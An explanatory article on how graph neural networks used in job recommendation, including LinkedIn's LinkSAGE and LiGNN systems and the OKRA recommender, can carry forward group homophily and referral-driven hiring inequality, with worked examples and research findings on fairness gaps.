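# Graph neural networks in hiring and recommendation: how same-group ties can reproduce discrimination

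## Networks, homophily and graph neural networks

Graph neural networks (GNNs) are machine-learning models for network data. They represent each person or thing partly by its own characteristics and partly by those of its neighbours in the network. Job platforms use them to help choose which vacancies to show to whom. For example, Ana, a warehouse supervisor, has applied for two logistics jobs on such a platform. Several other people who applied for both jobs also applied for a third, so the platform puts that vacancy near the top of Ana's list. If they had applied for different jobs, Ana would have seen a different list, even with the same profile.

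This is usually helpful. It becomes a fairness problem when most of the people whose behaviour shapes Ana's list share her sex, race, age or class, and their past applications and jobs reflect what employers were willing to offer that group.

### Graphs, embeddings and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. On a job platform, the nodes can be people, vacancies, skills or recruiters. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes LinkedIn's matching system and distinguishes interaction edges, such as a member's application to a job, from attribute edges, which link members, jobs and recruiters through something they share, such as a skill. In *LinkSAGE* (2024), another LinkedIn system, a click on a job is enough to create an edge. Some edges have a direction (Ana can follow Ben without Ben following Ana). A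 node's degree is the number of edges it has, and its in-degree counts only incoming edges, such as those from followers.

The model represents each node by a list of numbers, the node's embedding. At first these numbers come from the node itself, for instance from the text of a profile. Message passing then updates them in rounds, called layers. In each layer, the model combines the embeddings of a node's neighbours into a summary and merges it with the node's own embedding. The summary can be a sum, a mean or a maximum, according to the survey *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (2023).

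Suppose one number in Ana's embedding is 0.2, and her three neighbours have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in the same position. A layer that takes the plain average of all four gives Ana a new value of 2.4 / 4 = 0.6, which moves her from below all her neighbours to within their range. The effect on the distance between whole groups depends on who is connected to whom. Real models apply the same step to long lists of numbers, with weights set in training. A second layer brings in the neighbours' neighbours, because their values are already mixed into the neighbours' values after the first layer. Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022) put the usual depth at one or two layers in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*.

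A platform can turn embeddings into recommendations using link prediction, which scores pairs of nodes by how likely they are to be connected by an edge. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) describe the typical method, which is to multiply the two embeddings position by position, add up the products, and convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. If Ana's embedding is (0.6, 0.2) and a vacancy's is (0.9, 0.1), the total is 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56, which the usual conversion function, the sigmoid, turns into a score of about 0.64. The platform then lists the vacancies with the highest scores first.

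In practice, the GNN is often only one part of the system. *LiGNN* (2024) describes the ranking behind LinkedIn's Top Applicant Jobs, a paid feature that suggests jobs where a member has a better chance. It treats this ranking as link prediction and uses a GNN to produce member embeddings, which LinkedIn's engineers then added to their existing ranking models. A disparity in the final list could therefore come from the graph or from something else in the ranking.

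### Homophily and its measure

Homophily is the tendency of members of a group to have ties to one another more often than chance would produce. Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the term in 1954, and human networks without homophily are hard to find. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (Jackson, 2025) describes an early study by Verbrugge, who checked whether members of 240 categories, based on traits such as age, schooling, religion and profession, named one another as closest friends unusually often. They did in all 240 categories, and the excess was statistically significant in 225. In Detroit, the odds that a Catholic's closest friend was Catholic were 6.3 times the odds for a non-Catholic.

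Counting same-group ties is not enough, because a large group will have plenty of them even if everyone picks contacts at random. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, therefore subtract the group's share of the population:

h_i = (edges from group i to group i) / (all edges from group i) − (group i's share of all users)

A group is homophilic if its h is positive and heterophilic if its h is negative. An h of zero means that the group's ties are about what random mixing would give. Fabbri and colleagues split a sample of half a million users of Tuenti, a once-popular Spanish social network, into two groups at age 16. The smaller group made up 30% of users and sent 72% of its edges to its own members, so its h was 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42.

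The measure is awkward for comparing groups of different sizes, since a group with 30% of the users can never score above 0.70. A second group with 10% of the users that sends half its edges to its own members would have an h of 0.40, almost the same as the larger group's. But it would link to its own members at five times the chance rate, compared with 2.4 times for the larger group, so it would look more closed. The Coleman index, an older measure that divides h by the highest value the group could reach, reverses that ranking, giving 0.60 for the larger group and 0.44 for the smaller. Because the ranking depends on the measure, a claim that one group is "more homophilic" than another should include the formula used.

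### Preference, opportunity and rejection

None of these numbers shows what causes homophily. *Stochastic network formation and homophily* (2015), a survey of models of how networks grow, lists three possible causes. Members of the group may prefer one another, the rest of the population may not choose them, or they may seldom get the chance to meet anyone else. Opportunity and preference are hard to separate even in principle. Jackson's example is a student who goes to a university full of similar people. The friendships made there look like a result of who was around, but the student may have picked the university because the people there were similar.

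Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship*, used survey data from 84 American high schools to try to separate students' preference for same-race friends from their opportunities to meet them. Students who prefer their own race should make more friends where their race is well represented, because each new acquaintance is more likely to be someone they value. Without that preference, the number of friends should hardly change. They estimated that Black students valued a friendship with someone of another race 55% as much as one with another Black student. The figure was 75% for White students and 90% for Asian students. White students showed no bias in whom they met, but in a school where half the students were Asian, more than 90% of the people Asian students met would be Asian. Similar-looking clusters therefore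 came mostly from opportunity among Asian students and mostly from preference among White students.

That model treats the racial mix of a student's friends as the mix of the people the student met, so it cannot distinguish a student who approached classmates of another race and was rejected from one who never met them. Isolating rejection takes an experiment. In *LinkedOut?*, Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2025) created more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles, signalled race only through AI-generated photographs, and sent connection requests. Users were 13% less likely to accept a request from a Black profile. Black users' own preferences about whom to connect with cannot explain the difference, because the researchers controlled what every profile did.

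In *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?*, Cartier van Dissel, Lintner and colleagues (2026) analysed whom nearly 5,000 students in 228 Czech classrooms named as friends and whom they rejected. Students rejected classmates of the other gender more often than chance would predict. In classrooms with more students from other ethnic groups, students had more friends across ethnic lines because there were more people from other groups to befriend. Their estimated preference for their own ethnic group barely changed. Preference for one's own gender, however, grew stronger as the other gender's share rose. The ethnic result rests on few classrooms where Czech students were not the majority, and teenagers' friendships are at best a loose guide to professional contacts. Of these three studies, only the LinkedIn experiment observed job networks directly.

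A platform's graph records which ties exist, but not why they formed. Structural homophily refers to the pattern in the edges, whatever produced it. If 72% of a group's edges connect its members to each other, a GNN given the same features and edges computes the same embeddings whether the members sought one another out or people outside the group ignored their connection requests.

### Same group, same outcome

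So far homophily has meant ties between people of the same sex, race or age. In much of the technical literature, it means ties between nodes with the same label, which is the outcome the model has to predict, such as "hired" or "good credit risk". Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, define both kinds as a share of all edges, either those that join two nodes with the same label or those that join two nodes with the same sensitive attribute (the characteristic used to measure disparities).

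GNNs are often useful because of label homophily. If people who got an interview tend to be linked to others who got one, a person's neighbours carry information about that person's chances, and a GNN uses this information by averaging over the neighbours. Where label homophily is low, the neighbours' features mostly add noise, and Jiang and colleagues note that a GNN may then not outperform an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. Group homophily raises the fairness concern, because a person's neighbourhood can then reveal the person's group. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a model's embeddings can encode the sensitive attribute even if the model never receives it as an input.

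In the datasets researchers use most, group homophily is often higher than label homophily. Loveland and colleagues report 0.75 by label and 0.96 by region for a sample of Pokec, a Slovak social network, and 0.40 by label and 0.73 by nationality for a graph of professional basketball players. For a graph of German credit customers, *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports 0.59 by label and 0.81 by gender. These figures are raw shares, not adjusted for group size. In a population split 90 to 10, random mixing alone would produce 0.82. Researchers built the German graph by linking customers with similar records, and Loveland and colleagues warn that graphs made this way may not resemble the segregation of real social networks. Other features of a graph's structure can also affect fairness, as the title of *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) suggests.

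The two kinds of homophily can also coincide, which is a problem in hiring. If employers in a trade have mostly hired men, most people labeled "hired" are men, and edges between hired people are largely edges between men. The pattern that improves the model's accuracy is then to a large extent the same pattern that reveals sex, so an engineer cannot remove one and keep the other intact.

### Two fairness gaps

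One measure of how differently a model treats groups is the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes. Another is the equal opportunity gap, which is the same difference among only the people labelled "qualified" in the data. In the table, a model considers two groups of 100 people and recommends only people labelled "qualified" for interview.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
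|---|---|---|---|
| Label "qualified" | 60 | 30 | |
| Recommended | 48 | 24 | |
| Recommended, as share of the whole group | 48% | 24% | 24 points (demographic parity gap) |
| Recommended, as share of those with the label | 80% | 80% | 0 points (equal opportunity gap) |
| Recommended, as share of the truly qualified, if there are 60 in each group | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

This model has no equal opportunity gap, but whether that makes it fair depends on where the labels came from. If "qualified" means holding a licence the job requires, and 30 people in group B hold one, then the 24-point demographic parity gap reflects a real difference in who can do the work, though that difference may come from an older injustice in who could get the licence. But suppose "qualified" means "an employer hired this person before", and employers used to turn away half of group B's able candidates. Then 60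 people in group B could do the job, but the calculation leaves out 30 of them because they aren't labelled as qualified. The true equal opportunity gap is the 40 points in the last row. Loveland and colleagues report both gaps because people may have missed out due to their group rather than a lack of qualifications.

Link prediction complicates demographic parity because the model scores pairs rather than individuals. Kariotakis and Konar use a version that compares the average score of same-group pairs with that of cross-group pairs. This works for a people recommender, which suggests whom to follow or contact, but it does not apply directly to job recommendation because a vacancy has no sex or race. For job recommendation, the natural comparison is between the jobs, or the number of good jobs, that each group of users sees.

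### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A gap of either kind does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. American employment law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that an employer treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and it generally requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group, and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job. The classic disparate impact case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing test score for its better jobs, which kept out Black workers at a much higher rate, and it could not show that either requirement was related to doing the work. British and European law draw a broadly similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

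A GNN that learns group membership from the edges fits more naturally under disparate impact, which requires neither intent nor the sensitive attribute as an input. The size of the difference required and the burden of proof are separate legal questions. Disparate treatment can still apply, since an employer who knowingly uses a pattern of connections as a proxy for race is discriminating intentionally. Feeding race or sex into the model to reduce a disparate impact may also raise the question of whether the correction is itself disparate treatment.

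## How divided job networks produce unequal hiring without an algorithm

People found jobs through social contacts long before platforms recommended openings. *The Effects of Social Networks on Employment and Inequality* (Calvó-Armengol and Jackson, 2004) cites Mark Granovetter's survey of a Massachusetts town, which found that more than half of jobs came through such contacts, and an earlier study by Albert Rees that put the share above 60%. These surveys are decades old, but Evsyukova and colleagues, drawing on a 2011 review, put the American share at around half.

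People also tend to find jobs through contacts in their own group. *A Social Network Analysis of Occupational Segregation* (Buhai and van der Leij, 2021) cites a national sample of young Americans in which men who found jobs through contacts got the information from other men 87% of the time, and women got it from other women 70% of the time. Even in male-dominated work such as operating machines, 81% of the women hired through a referral were referred by a woman.

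A group can lose out in a divided job network whether or not other people turn its members away.

### Discrimination in who gets connected

The LinkedIn experiment by Evsyukova and colleagues measured what people lose when they are turned away. The researchers created 408 profiles of young men with a business degree and a year of office work, eight for each American state and Washington, D.C. The profiles came in pairs with equivalent CVs and racially ambiguous names such as Michael. The researchers varied race with an algorithm that changed the skin tone and facial features of an AI-generated face but kept the same expression, hairstyle and clothing. In an online test, about 500 people judged these pictures to be computer-generated no more often than they did photographs of real people.

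Around 20,000 users then received one request from a Black profile and one from a White profile, four weeks apart. The researchers took the users from LinkedIn's contact suggestions, but pooled the suggestions by state and assigned them at random so that the platform's choices could not favour either race. Users accepted 23% of requests from Black profiles and 26% from White ones, the 13% difference reported earlier. After eight weeks, the average Black profile had 23.1 contacts and the average White profile had 26.2. The relative gap appeared in the first week, stayed about the same size, and was present in all but six states.

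Women favoured White profiles more than men did (a gap of 4.3 percentage points against 1.9), and younger users favoured them more than older users did. The researchers had surveyed labour economists, who predicted the opposite for both gender and age. Black users also seemed to favour White profiles slightly, but they made up only about 6% of the sample, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that they had no preference. If this preference is real, the missing ties do not come from each group keeping to itself, which is how most economic models represent homophily.

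In the second stage, the researchers first swapped the photographs within half of the pairs so that Black and White profiles had, on average, the same networks. They then sent the new contacts 3,319 messages asking for career advice. Messages from Black profiles received a reply 20.4% of the time and those from White profiles 21.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The replies were equally useful. Race apparently affected how users judged strangers, but not how they treated people already in their network. One explanation the researchers favour is that users look less closely at a Black stranger's profile before deciding whether to connect, and later trust their own decision to accept.

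Equal treatment at the second stage did not make up for the refusals at the first. The researchers estimated how many replies each profile would have received by writing to everyone in its original network, and got 4.31 for Black profiles and 5.36 for White ones, or 24% more. They attribute this gap almost entirely to the earlier refusals, but a 13% larger network would produce only 13% more replies at the same reply rate, which is a little over half of the gap. The rest comes from slightly lower reply rates for Black profiles in the estimate. Because the direct comparison of reply rates showed no significant difference, the 13% gap in connections is the firmer result.

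The experiment covers young men in one country, and the researchers warn that people may respond differently to women's requests. The fictitious profiles started with no contacts and wrote to strangers chosen for them, whereas real people decide whom to approach. The experiment measured advice, so it does not show how many interviews or jobs people lose by having a smaller network. The size of the gap is at least plausible outside the experiment, because LinkedIn's own data suggest that Black members' networks are about 15% smaller than White members', though discrimination is only one possible reason.

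### Why employers keep using referrals

Employers have good reasons to hire through contacts. Jackson points out that an interview shows little about whether someone will be reliable or stay, while a current employee often knows both the job and the candidate. Some employers also want more people like their best staff, such as those willing to work odd shifts, and can easily look among their employees' friends. In the research Jackson reviews, workers hired through referrals tend to be more productive and stay longer, perhaps partly because they have friends at work.

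*The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) models a labor market in which referred and unreferred candidates are equally able on average. A referral lets the employer see how productive a candidate would be, and the employer hires only the referred candidates who would be more productive than the average open applicant. Referred employees therefore outperform other employees, and so do employees from any group that gets more referrals. A person or algorithm that judged the groups by their employees would wrongly conclude that the group with more referrals was more able.

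### How referral rates set a group's share of jobs

A small invented example shows how referrals alone can hold a group below its share of the population. A minority makes up 30% of a population of equally able people. In each round, every employee refers one person for one job, and referrals fill all the jobs. Majority employees refer someone from their own group 90% of the time, and minority employees do so 60% of the time. If x is the minority's current share of jobs, its share in the next round is

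x' = 0.6x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.5x

Even though no employer prefers majority candidates, the minority's share eventually settles at 20%, wherever it starts. From a proportional 30%, it falls to 25%, then 22.5%, then 21.25%, and continues toward 20%. It rises to the same level if it starts at 10%.

Referral rates affect the minority's eventual share. If the majority refers its own group at rate a and the minority refers its own at rate b, the minority's share settles at (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)], unless both rates are 100%.

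| Majority refers own group | Minority refers own group | Minority's long-run share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% (no homophily) |
| 90% | about 77% | 30% |
| about 83% | 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | same as at the start |

The minority's shortfall depends on how many jobs each group passes to the other, not on homophily alone. In the original example, when the minority holds 30% of jobs, majority employees pass 7% of all jobs to minority candidates (0.7 × 0.1), while minority employees pass 12% to majority candidates (0.3 × 0.4). The minority therefore loses five percentage points in the first round. Raising its own-group rate from 60% to about 77% removes the shortfall, even though it makes the network more divided. Bolte and colleagues call referrals balanced when each group would receive its proportional share if it already held its proportional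 share of jobs.

In this example, referrals balance if and only if the two groups have the same Coleman index. Otherwise, the group with the higher index gets more than its share. Here that is the majority, whose index is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67, compared with 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 for the minority. The simpler measure, h, would give the wrong prediction because it is larger for the minority (0.30 against 0.20).

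Employers also hire people nobody referred. If referrals fill only half the jobs and the other half go to the groups in proportion to their numbers, the minority's share settles at about 27%, and its shortfall shrinks from ten percentage points to just over three.

### A shortfall from equal starting points

The invented example assumes that the two groups refer at different rates. *Seeing Through Color Blindness* (Okafor, 2025) derives different rates from a model in which both groups behave the same way. The groups have the same ability, initial employment and number of ties per person, and employers cannot see anyone's race. When people meet, they are somewhat more likely to form a tie with someone from their own group, and this bias is equally strong in both groups.

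Okafor illustrates this with two majority employees and one minority employee who meet two majority candidates and one minority candidate. Two people form a tie with probability 2/3 if they are from the same group and 1/3 if they are from different groups. A majority employee can expect 4/3 ties with majority candidates and 1/3 of a tie with the minority candidate, so 80% of that employee's ties are within the group. The minority employee can expect 2/3 of a tie with each group, so only 50% of that employee's ties are within the group. If each employee makes one referral, the minority candidate receives (2/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 30% of the referrals, less than the proportional share of one-third. The same bias toward same-group ties keeps more referrals inside the larger group because that group has more candidates to refer.

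The 90% and 60% rates in the earlier example are close to what equal bias in both groups would produce. A majority employee there is 3.9 times as likely to refer a given member of their own group as a given member of the other group, and a minority employee is 3.5 times as likely.

Because referred workers earn more in Okafor's model, the minority's expected wage falls as well. Using a national survey of American adolescents' friendships, Okafor estimates that this mechanism alone could put Black workers' expected wages up to 3.2% below White workers', and treats the estimate as a lower bound. School friendships are a rough substitute for job contacts, so the estimate suggests that the effect could be more than trivial but does not measure its size in the American labour market.

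The result also depends on the definition of "equal homophily." If it means that both groups refer their own members the same percentage of the time, as in the 90%/90% row of the table, the minority gets more than its share of referrals. Okafor reasonably rejects this definition because referring one's own group 99% of the time means little if that group is 99% of the population. But Okafor also writes that the majority would still receive more referrals per person under this definition, and the paper's own formulas give the opposite result. With a 70% majority and own-group referral rates of 90%, each minority candidate would expect about 1.13 referrals for every 0.94 a majority candidate expects.

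The shortfall therefore depends on the assumption that people meet the two groups roughly in proportion to their size. If a minority mostly meets its own members, as the high-school study described earlier estimated for Asian students, the shortfall could shrink or reverse. Okafor finds that a minority with a strong enough same-group bias gets its full share of referrals. Having more ties can also help, but with the other settings at 0.8, no number of ties is enough for a full share once the majority exceeds about 63% of the workforce.

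### How an existing gap lasts

In Calvó-Armengol and Jackson's earlier model, people hear about vacancies from employed contacts, so they are more likely to find work when their friends have jobs. Their chance of finding work falls the longer they have been unemployed, because a long spell without work suggests that their contacts are out of work too. Jackson's *Networks in Labor Markets* extends the result to wages, with a better job for a contact, or for a contact's contact, improving a person's own prospects.

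The gap persists when staying in the labour market takes money or effort. A group that starts with fewer jobs hears about fewer openings, so more of its members drop out, which leaves those who remain with fewer useful contacts. Buhai and van der Leij object that this drop-out result relies heavily on an example in which the two groups have no ties to each other and already differ greatly in employment. Because the example assumes a gap from the start, it can show how a gap survives but doesn't explain how it arises.

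Bolte and colleagues model the gap across generations. Each retiring employee refers one younger person to their employer. If that person does not beat the average of the open pool, the employer hires someone from the pool at random or leaves the job empty. A referral is therefore an extra chance at a job. Referrals also hurt people who don't have one, because candidates rejected by other employers enter the pool and lower its average, which makes employers more willing to hire a mediocre referred candidate.

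If one group starts with more than its share of jobs and referrals do not favour the other group, the other group has lower employment and lower wages in every later generation. When referrals are balanced and employers find it worthwhile to hire from the pool, the gap eventually closes. It closes even if everyone refers only their own group, which leaves the gap unchanged in the invented example, because the excluded group can also be hired from the pool. With strong homophily, this could still take many generations.

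Balance may not be enough if people have to pay for training before they know whether anyone will refer them. Members of the group with fewer referrals have less to gain from training, so fewer of them train, and employers then have less reason to hire them. In an example from Bolte and colleagues, training succeeds 90% of the time and a trained worker produces output worth 1. If training costs 0.01, employment evens out between two groups of equal size, but if it costs 0.075, the group that started ahead stays ahead permanently.

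Unequal referrals also waste talent in this model, because a second referral for the same person doesn't help employers find anyone new. If both groups refer only their own members, total output is higher the closer each group's employment is to its share of the population. In that case, a small, one-off increase in the disadvantaged group's employment usually raises both that group's employment and total output in every later period. Larger increases can temporarily backfire. More referrals leave more rejected candidates in the pool, so employers lower their standards for referred candidates, which most benefits the group with more referrals.

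The best current evidence on mobility is consistent with these models but does not prove them. Jackson reports that differences in how often poorer and richer people are friends can predict two-thirds of the differences in upward mobility between American communities. The link between a community's inequality and its immobility disappears once researchers account for these friendships. These results would be expected if people find opportunities through their contacts. However, friends also influence each other through advice and expectations about education, so the results cannot show how much of the effect comes from job referrals.

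### When segregation raises employment

Buhai and van der Leij apply the same idea to the choice of occupation. In their model, two groups of equal size and ability, the Reds and the Greens, choose between two occupations that require different training. They make the contacts that help them find work only after this choice. People are more likely to befriend members of their own group, and their chance of getting a job rises with the number of friends who have the same training.

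Under the model's conditions on wages, even slight homophily makes an even mix unstable. If a few more Reds than Greens train in medicine, Reds who train in it gain more useful contacts than Greens who do, so more Reds choose it. When the two occupations are about equally attractive, the groups end up in separate occupations. When one is much better, one group moves into it entirely and the other splits between the two. The group that concentrates in one occupation always has the higher employment rate, because all its members can help one another find work. If homophily is strong and the occupations differ enough, that group also earns more.

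A planner maximizing total welfare could choose segregation. Suppose both groups work in both occupations, with more Reds in the better one. The planner moves one Red into it and one Green out. Each occupation has as many workers as before, so wages barely change, but both people now have more friends in their occupation and are more likely to find a job. The Reds and Greens who stay in the occupations those two left lose contacts. The gains outweigh these losses as long as the benefit of an extra friend does not fall too quickly. The exact condition is s''(x) > −(4/λ)s'(x), where s(x) is the chance of employment with x friends in the same occupation and λ is the extra probability of a tie within one's own group. When it holds, every social optimum involves complete or partial segregation.

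This argument against integration is weaker than it sounds. The planner adds up everyone's expected utility and gives no separate weight to equality between the groups, and Buhai and van der Leij say that a case for integration has to rest on a concern for equality. They also hold λ fixed. If working and studying together made people more willing to form ties across groups, they would lose fewer contacts through integration than the model implies.

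The finding also seems to conflict with that of Bolte and colleagues, who find that a more even spread of jobs raises output. The two models differ in the benefit of additional contacts. In Buhai and van der Leij's model, each additional friend in the same occupation makes a job more likely, so concentrating friends in one occupation can be beneficial, whereas in Bolte and colleagues' model, a second referral for the same person adds nothing to output, so concentrating referrals is wasteful. Which model is closer to a real labour market depends largely on how much one more contact helps a well-connected person compared with someone who has none.

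## How job platforms turn people and jobs into a graph

Referrals reach only people who know an employee, but a job platform can show a vacancy to people with no contacts at the company. It could therefore give groups that get few referrals another way to find jobs. Whether it does depends partly on which edges the engineers put in the graph and what produced those edges.

*LinkSAGE* describes LinkedIn's job graph, which serves a platform with more than a billion members and about 85 million job applications a week. The graph connects two members only through something they share, such as an employer, a job title or a vacancy they both applied for, and has no friendship edges.

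### What goes into the graph

The graph has 1 billion member nodes, 50 million job nodes, and four other types of node for attributes that members and jobs share. One of these attributes, the position, combines a company with a title, so "warehouse supervisor at one logistics firm" is a separate node from "warehouse supervisor". LinkedIn's engineers chose the attributes after interviewing job seekers and recruiters and analysing data on who got hired.

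| Attribute | Nodes | Edges to members | Edges to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 25,000 | 1 billion | 46 million |
| Company | 25 million | 966 million | 42 million |
| Position | 195 million | 139 million | 41 million |
| Skill | 41,000 | 1.2 billion | 33 million |

Other edges join members directly to jobs. The graph has 2.7 billion seeker-engagement edges, which are created when members click on, save or apply for jobs. Another 26 million edges record recruiters' actions, such as contacting a member about a job.

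The engineers added skills because their first version of the graph was too sparse for information to travel far. The average member lists 17 or 18 skills and the average job more than 30, many of them irrelevant to matching. A separate model therefore scores how relevant each skill is, and the graph keeps only the top ones, about 1.2 per member and 0.67 per job. The skills in the graph thus depend on that model's scores as well as on what people wrote in their profiles. Adding skill nodes improved recall (the share of suitable jobs the model finds) by 1.5% in tests on past data.

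### From the graph to a list of jobs

LinkSAGE learns link prediction from triples of a member, a job, and a label showing whether they match. For each member and job, the system first fetches a sample of neighbours, because some nodes have too many to read in full. The average title node is connected to about 40,000 members. The sample can be random, or weighted towards nodes that short random walks from the starting node often reach.

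An encoder then turns each sample into an embedding. LinkedIn uses GraphSAGE, a type of GNN that learns a rule for combining neighbours instead of storing a learned embedding for every node, so it can also handle a newly posted vacancy. The encoder can weight all sampled neighbours equally or use attention, which computes a weight for each one. If four neighbours of Ana, the warehouse supervisor, have the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in one position, equal weights give 0.5, while attention weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.7.

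A decoder scores the pair. One version multiplies the two embeddings, as described earlier, and during training it scores every member in a batch against every job in that batch. A batch of three matching pairs produces nine scores, and the model learns to raise the three for the real matches and lower the other six. Some of those six may pair a member with a job they would have liked but never saw.

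LinkedIn discards the decoder after training and passes only the encoder's embeddings to its separate ranking models. It also uses the embeddings earlier in job search to select which vacancies get ranked, so a low score can keep a job off the list. Because an average posting lasts only about three weeks, the system recalculates a job's embedding soon after new members engage with the job. Under the previous system, a new job could wait a day for its first embedding.

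### How group patterns could enter

The graph has no node types for sex or race. Group patterns could still reach the embeddings in several ways, but these are inferences from the design, and the LinkSAGE experiments did not test for them.

Employers are the graph's most direct link to the referral networks described in the previous section. Suppose a logistics firm has hired mostly through its employees' contacts, and 85% of its staff are men. The graph does not record who recommended whom, but it connects all these men to the same company node. Leaving friendships out of the graph therefore does not remove their effects if friendship helped decide who works where. Titles and skills can have a similar effect when an occupation is segregated by sex, because a member's title is then a fairly good predictor of their sex.

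Past applications may matter more for jobs. The published totals work out to an average of 54 seeker-engagement edges per job, compared with about three attribute edges. The people who clicked on a job could easily shape its embedding more than its title does, depending on how the system samples and weights neighbours. If nine of the first ten applicants for a supervisor's job are men, the job's embedding may move closer to those of men with similar histories. The platform then shows the job to more such men, some of them apply, and their applications become new edges.

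Applications also carry information that job seekers want the system to use. Some people avoid night shifts or long commutes, and a platform that ignored what they had clicked on would waste their time. But an application can reflect a preference, a belief about which employers are worth trying, or which jobs the platform showed, and the edge does not record which of these led to it.

Of the data in the graph, recruiters' choices come closest to discrimination in the ordinary sense. The graph has only about one recruiter edge for every hundred seeker-engagement edges, but recruiter edges probably matter more than that ratio suggests. When LinkedIn later added more edges between recruiters and members, positive responses from recruiters rose by 20% in its test on Top Applicant Jobs, a paid feature. A model that predicts recruiters' behaviour well would also predict any bias in it. If recruiters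 in some trade rarely contact older applicants, the model would learn to send those applicants elsewhere.

### Better results for members with little data

LinkedIn tested the embeddings in A/B tests, which randomly assign members to the old or the new version of a system. In its main job recommendation service, the new version increased qualified applications by 2.2%, counting an application as qualified if the applicant matches the job's listed attributes or the employer's targeting. Members also dismissed 6.0% fewer jobs for each one they applied to. In job search, total applications rose by 0.5%, but qualified ones did not increase. Qualified applications are a better measure than clicks, but they don't measure whether applicants receive job offers.

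Members about whom LinkedIn had little data gained more. Among them, qualified applications rose by 3.2% for people looking casually, 2.8% for those open to a job and 2.6% for urgent seekers, who had applied for a job in the past four weeks. Their dismissals per application fell by 14% to 25%. Message passing may explain this. If Ana has not used the site for a year, the system has almost no data on her recent interests, but it can use data from people with her title, employer and skills. That helps if she wants the same kinds of jobs as they do, but it may hold her back if she is trying to leave warehousing.

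*LinkSAGE* presents these gains as an improvement in equity and says the system could promote "equality and inclusivity" in job recommendations. The published results divide members only by how actively they are looking for work, so they do not support that claim for women, ethnic minorities or older workers. A 3% gain for infrequent visitors could mean that everyone gained 3% or, if men made 60% of the group's applications, that men gained 5% and women gained nothing. Helping people with thin records is a real benefit, and some of them surely belong to disadvantaged groups, but the paper does not report the effect on those groups.

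### LinkedIn's wider graph

*LiGNN* covers much more of the site, including posts, advertisements and suggestions of people to connect with. Its combined graph has up to a hundred billion nodes and several hundred billion edges. It contains affinity edges as well as engagement and attribute edges. Affinity edges connect members to the people whose posts they have engaged with, so these interactions can directly influence a member's embedding.

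The people recommender goes further and uses the connections between members themselves. It weights each connection by how much the two members' networks overlap:

weight = (number of shared connections) / √(first member's connections × second member's connections)

Suppose Ana has 100 connections, Ben has 400, and they share 40. Their edge has a weight of 40 / √(100 × 400) = 0.2. If they shared 80, it would be 0.4. In a divided network, people in the same group tend to share more contacts, so this formula would usually give same-group edges more weight than cross-group ones. Homophily then affects both which edges exist and how much they count. Adding the embeddings to the system that finds candidates for "people you may know" increased new connections by 2.4%.

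LiGNN also adds artificial edges, because a GNN has little information to combine for members with very few connections. It links each of the least connected 30% of nodes to about 50 similar nodes among the most connected 10%. For members, it measures similarity by using a language model to process their profiles. The technique improved predictions for the feed and for advertisements, but it also means that predictions about the least active members draw on the behavior of the most active. If most of the very active warehouse supervisors are men, a woman with a similar profile who rarely logs in could be linked mostly to men, and the system could attribute to her interests she does not share. LiGNN's published results do not show whether this happens.

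### A job recommender with measured regional gaps

In *OKRA*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2025) built a graph-based job recommender outside LinkedIn and did measure how it treated urban and rural groups. They trained it on data from an unnamed company with candidates and vacancies in the Netherlands, and separately on data from the Chinese job site Zhaopin. The Dutch data included candidates' work histories, skills, languages and driving licences, and labels ranging from rejection through a trial period to a successful hire.

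Unlike LinkSAGE, which calculates one embedding for a member and reuses it for every job, OKRA evaluates each possible match separately. It follows random paths of up to seven steps to extract a small graph around one candidate and one vacancy. A language model processes the start of the CV and of the job advertisement, and GNN layers combine this text with the rest of the graph. OKRA then produces two scores, one from the candidate's side and one from the company's, and ranks vacancies by their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average would be. If the candidate's side scores 80 and the company's side scores 20, the harmonic mean is 32, while the ordinary average is 50.

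The table compares OKRA with other models on the Dutch data. Accuracy is nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the best matches are nearer the top of a list of ten. The candidate gap is accuracy for rural candidates minus accuracy for urban ones. The vacancy gap is the rural share of recommended vacancies minus the rural share of all vacancies (65.8%).

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Candidate gap | Vacancy gap |
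|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matches distinctive words) | Text | 0.39 | −0.001 | −10.2 points |
| Doc2Vec | Text | 0.34 | −0.086 | −6.2 points |
| e5 (general language model) | Text | 0.41 | −0.067 | −4.7 points |
| conSultantBERT (recruitment language model) | Text | 0.39 | +0.017 | −3.5 points |
| GraphTransformer | Graph | 0.65 | −0.046 | −7.1 points |
| OKRA | Graph | 0.77 | −0.066 | −6.0 points |

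OKRA was by far the most accurate model, but rural vacancies made up only about 60% of its recommendations, and it served rural candidates less well than urban ones. The graph is unlikely to be the main cause, because models that read only text showed similar gaps. TF-IDF, which doesn't learn from past matches or use a network, had the worst vacancy gap. There was no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness, although Schellingerhout and colleagues had expected one.

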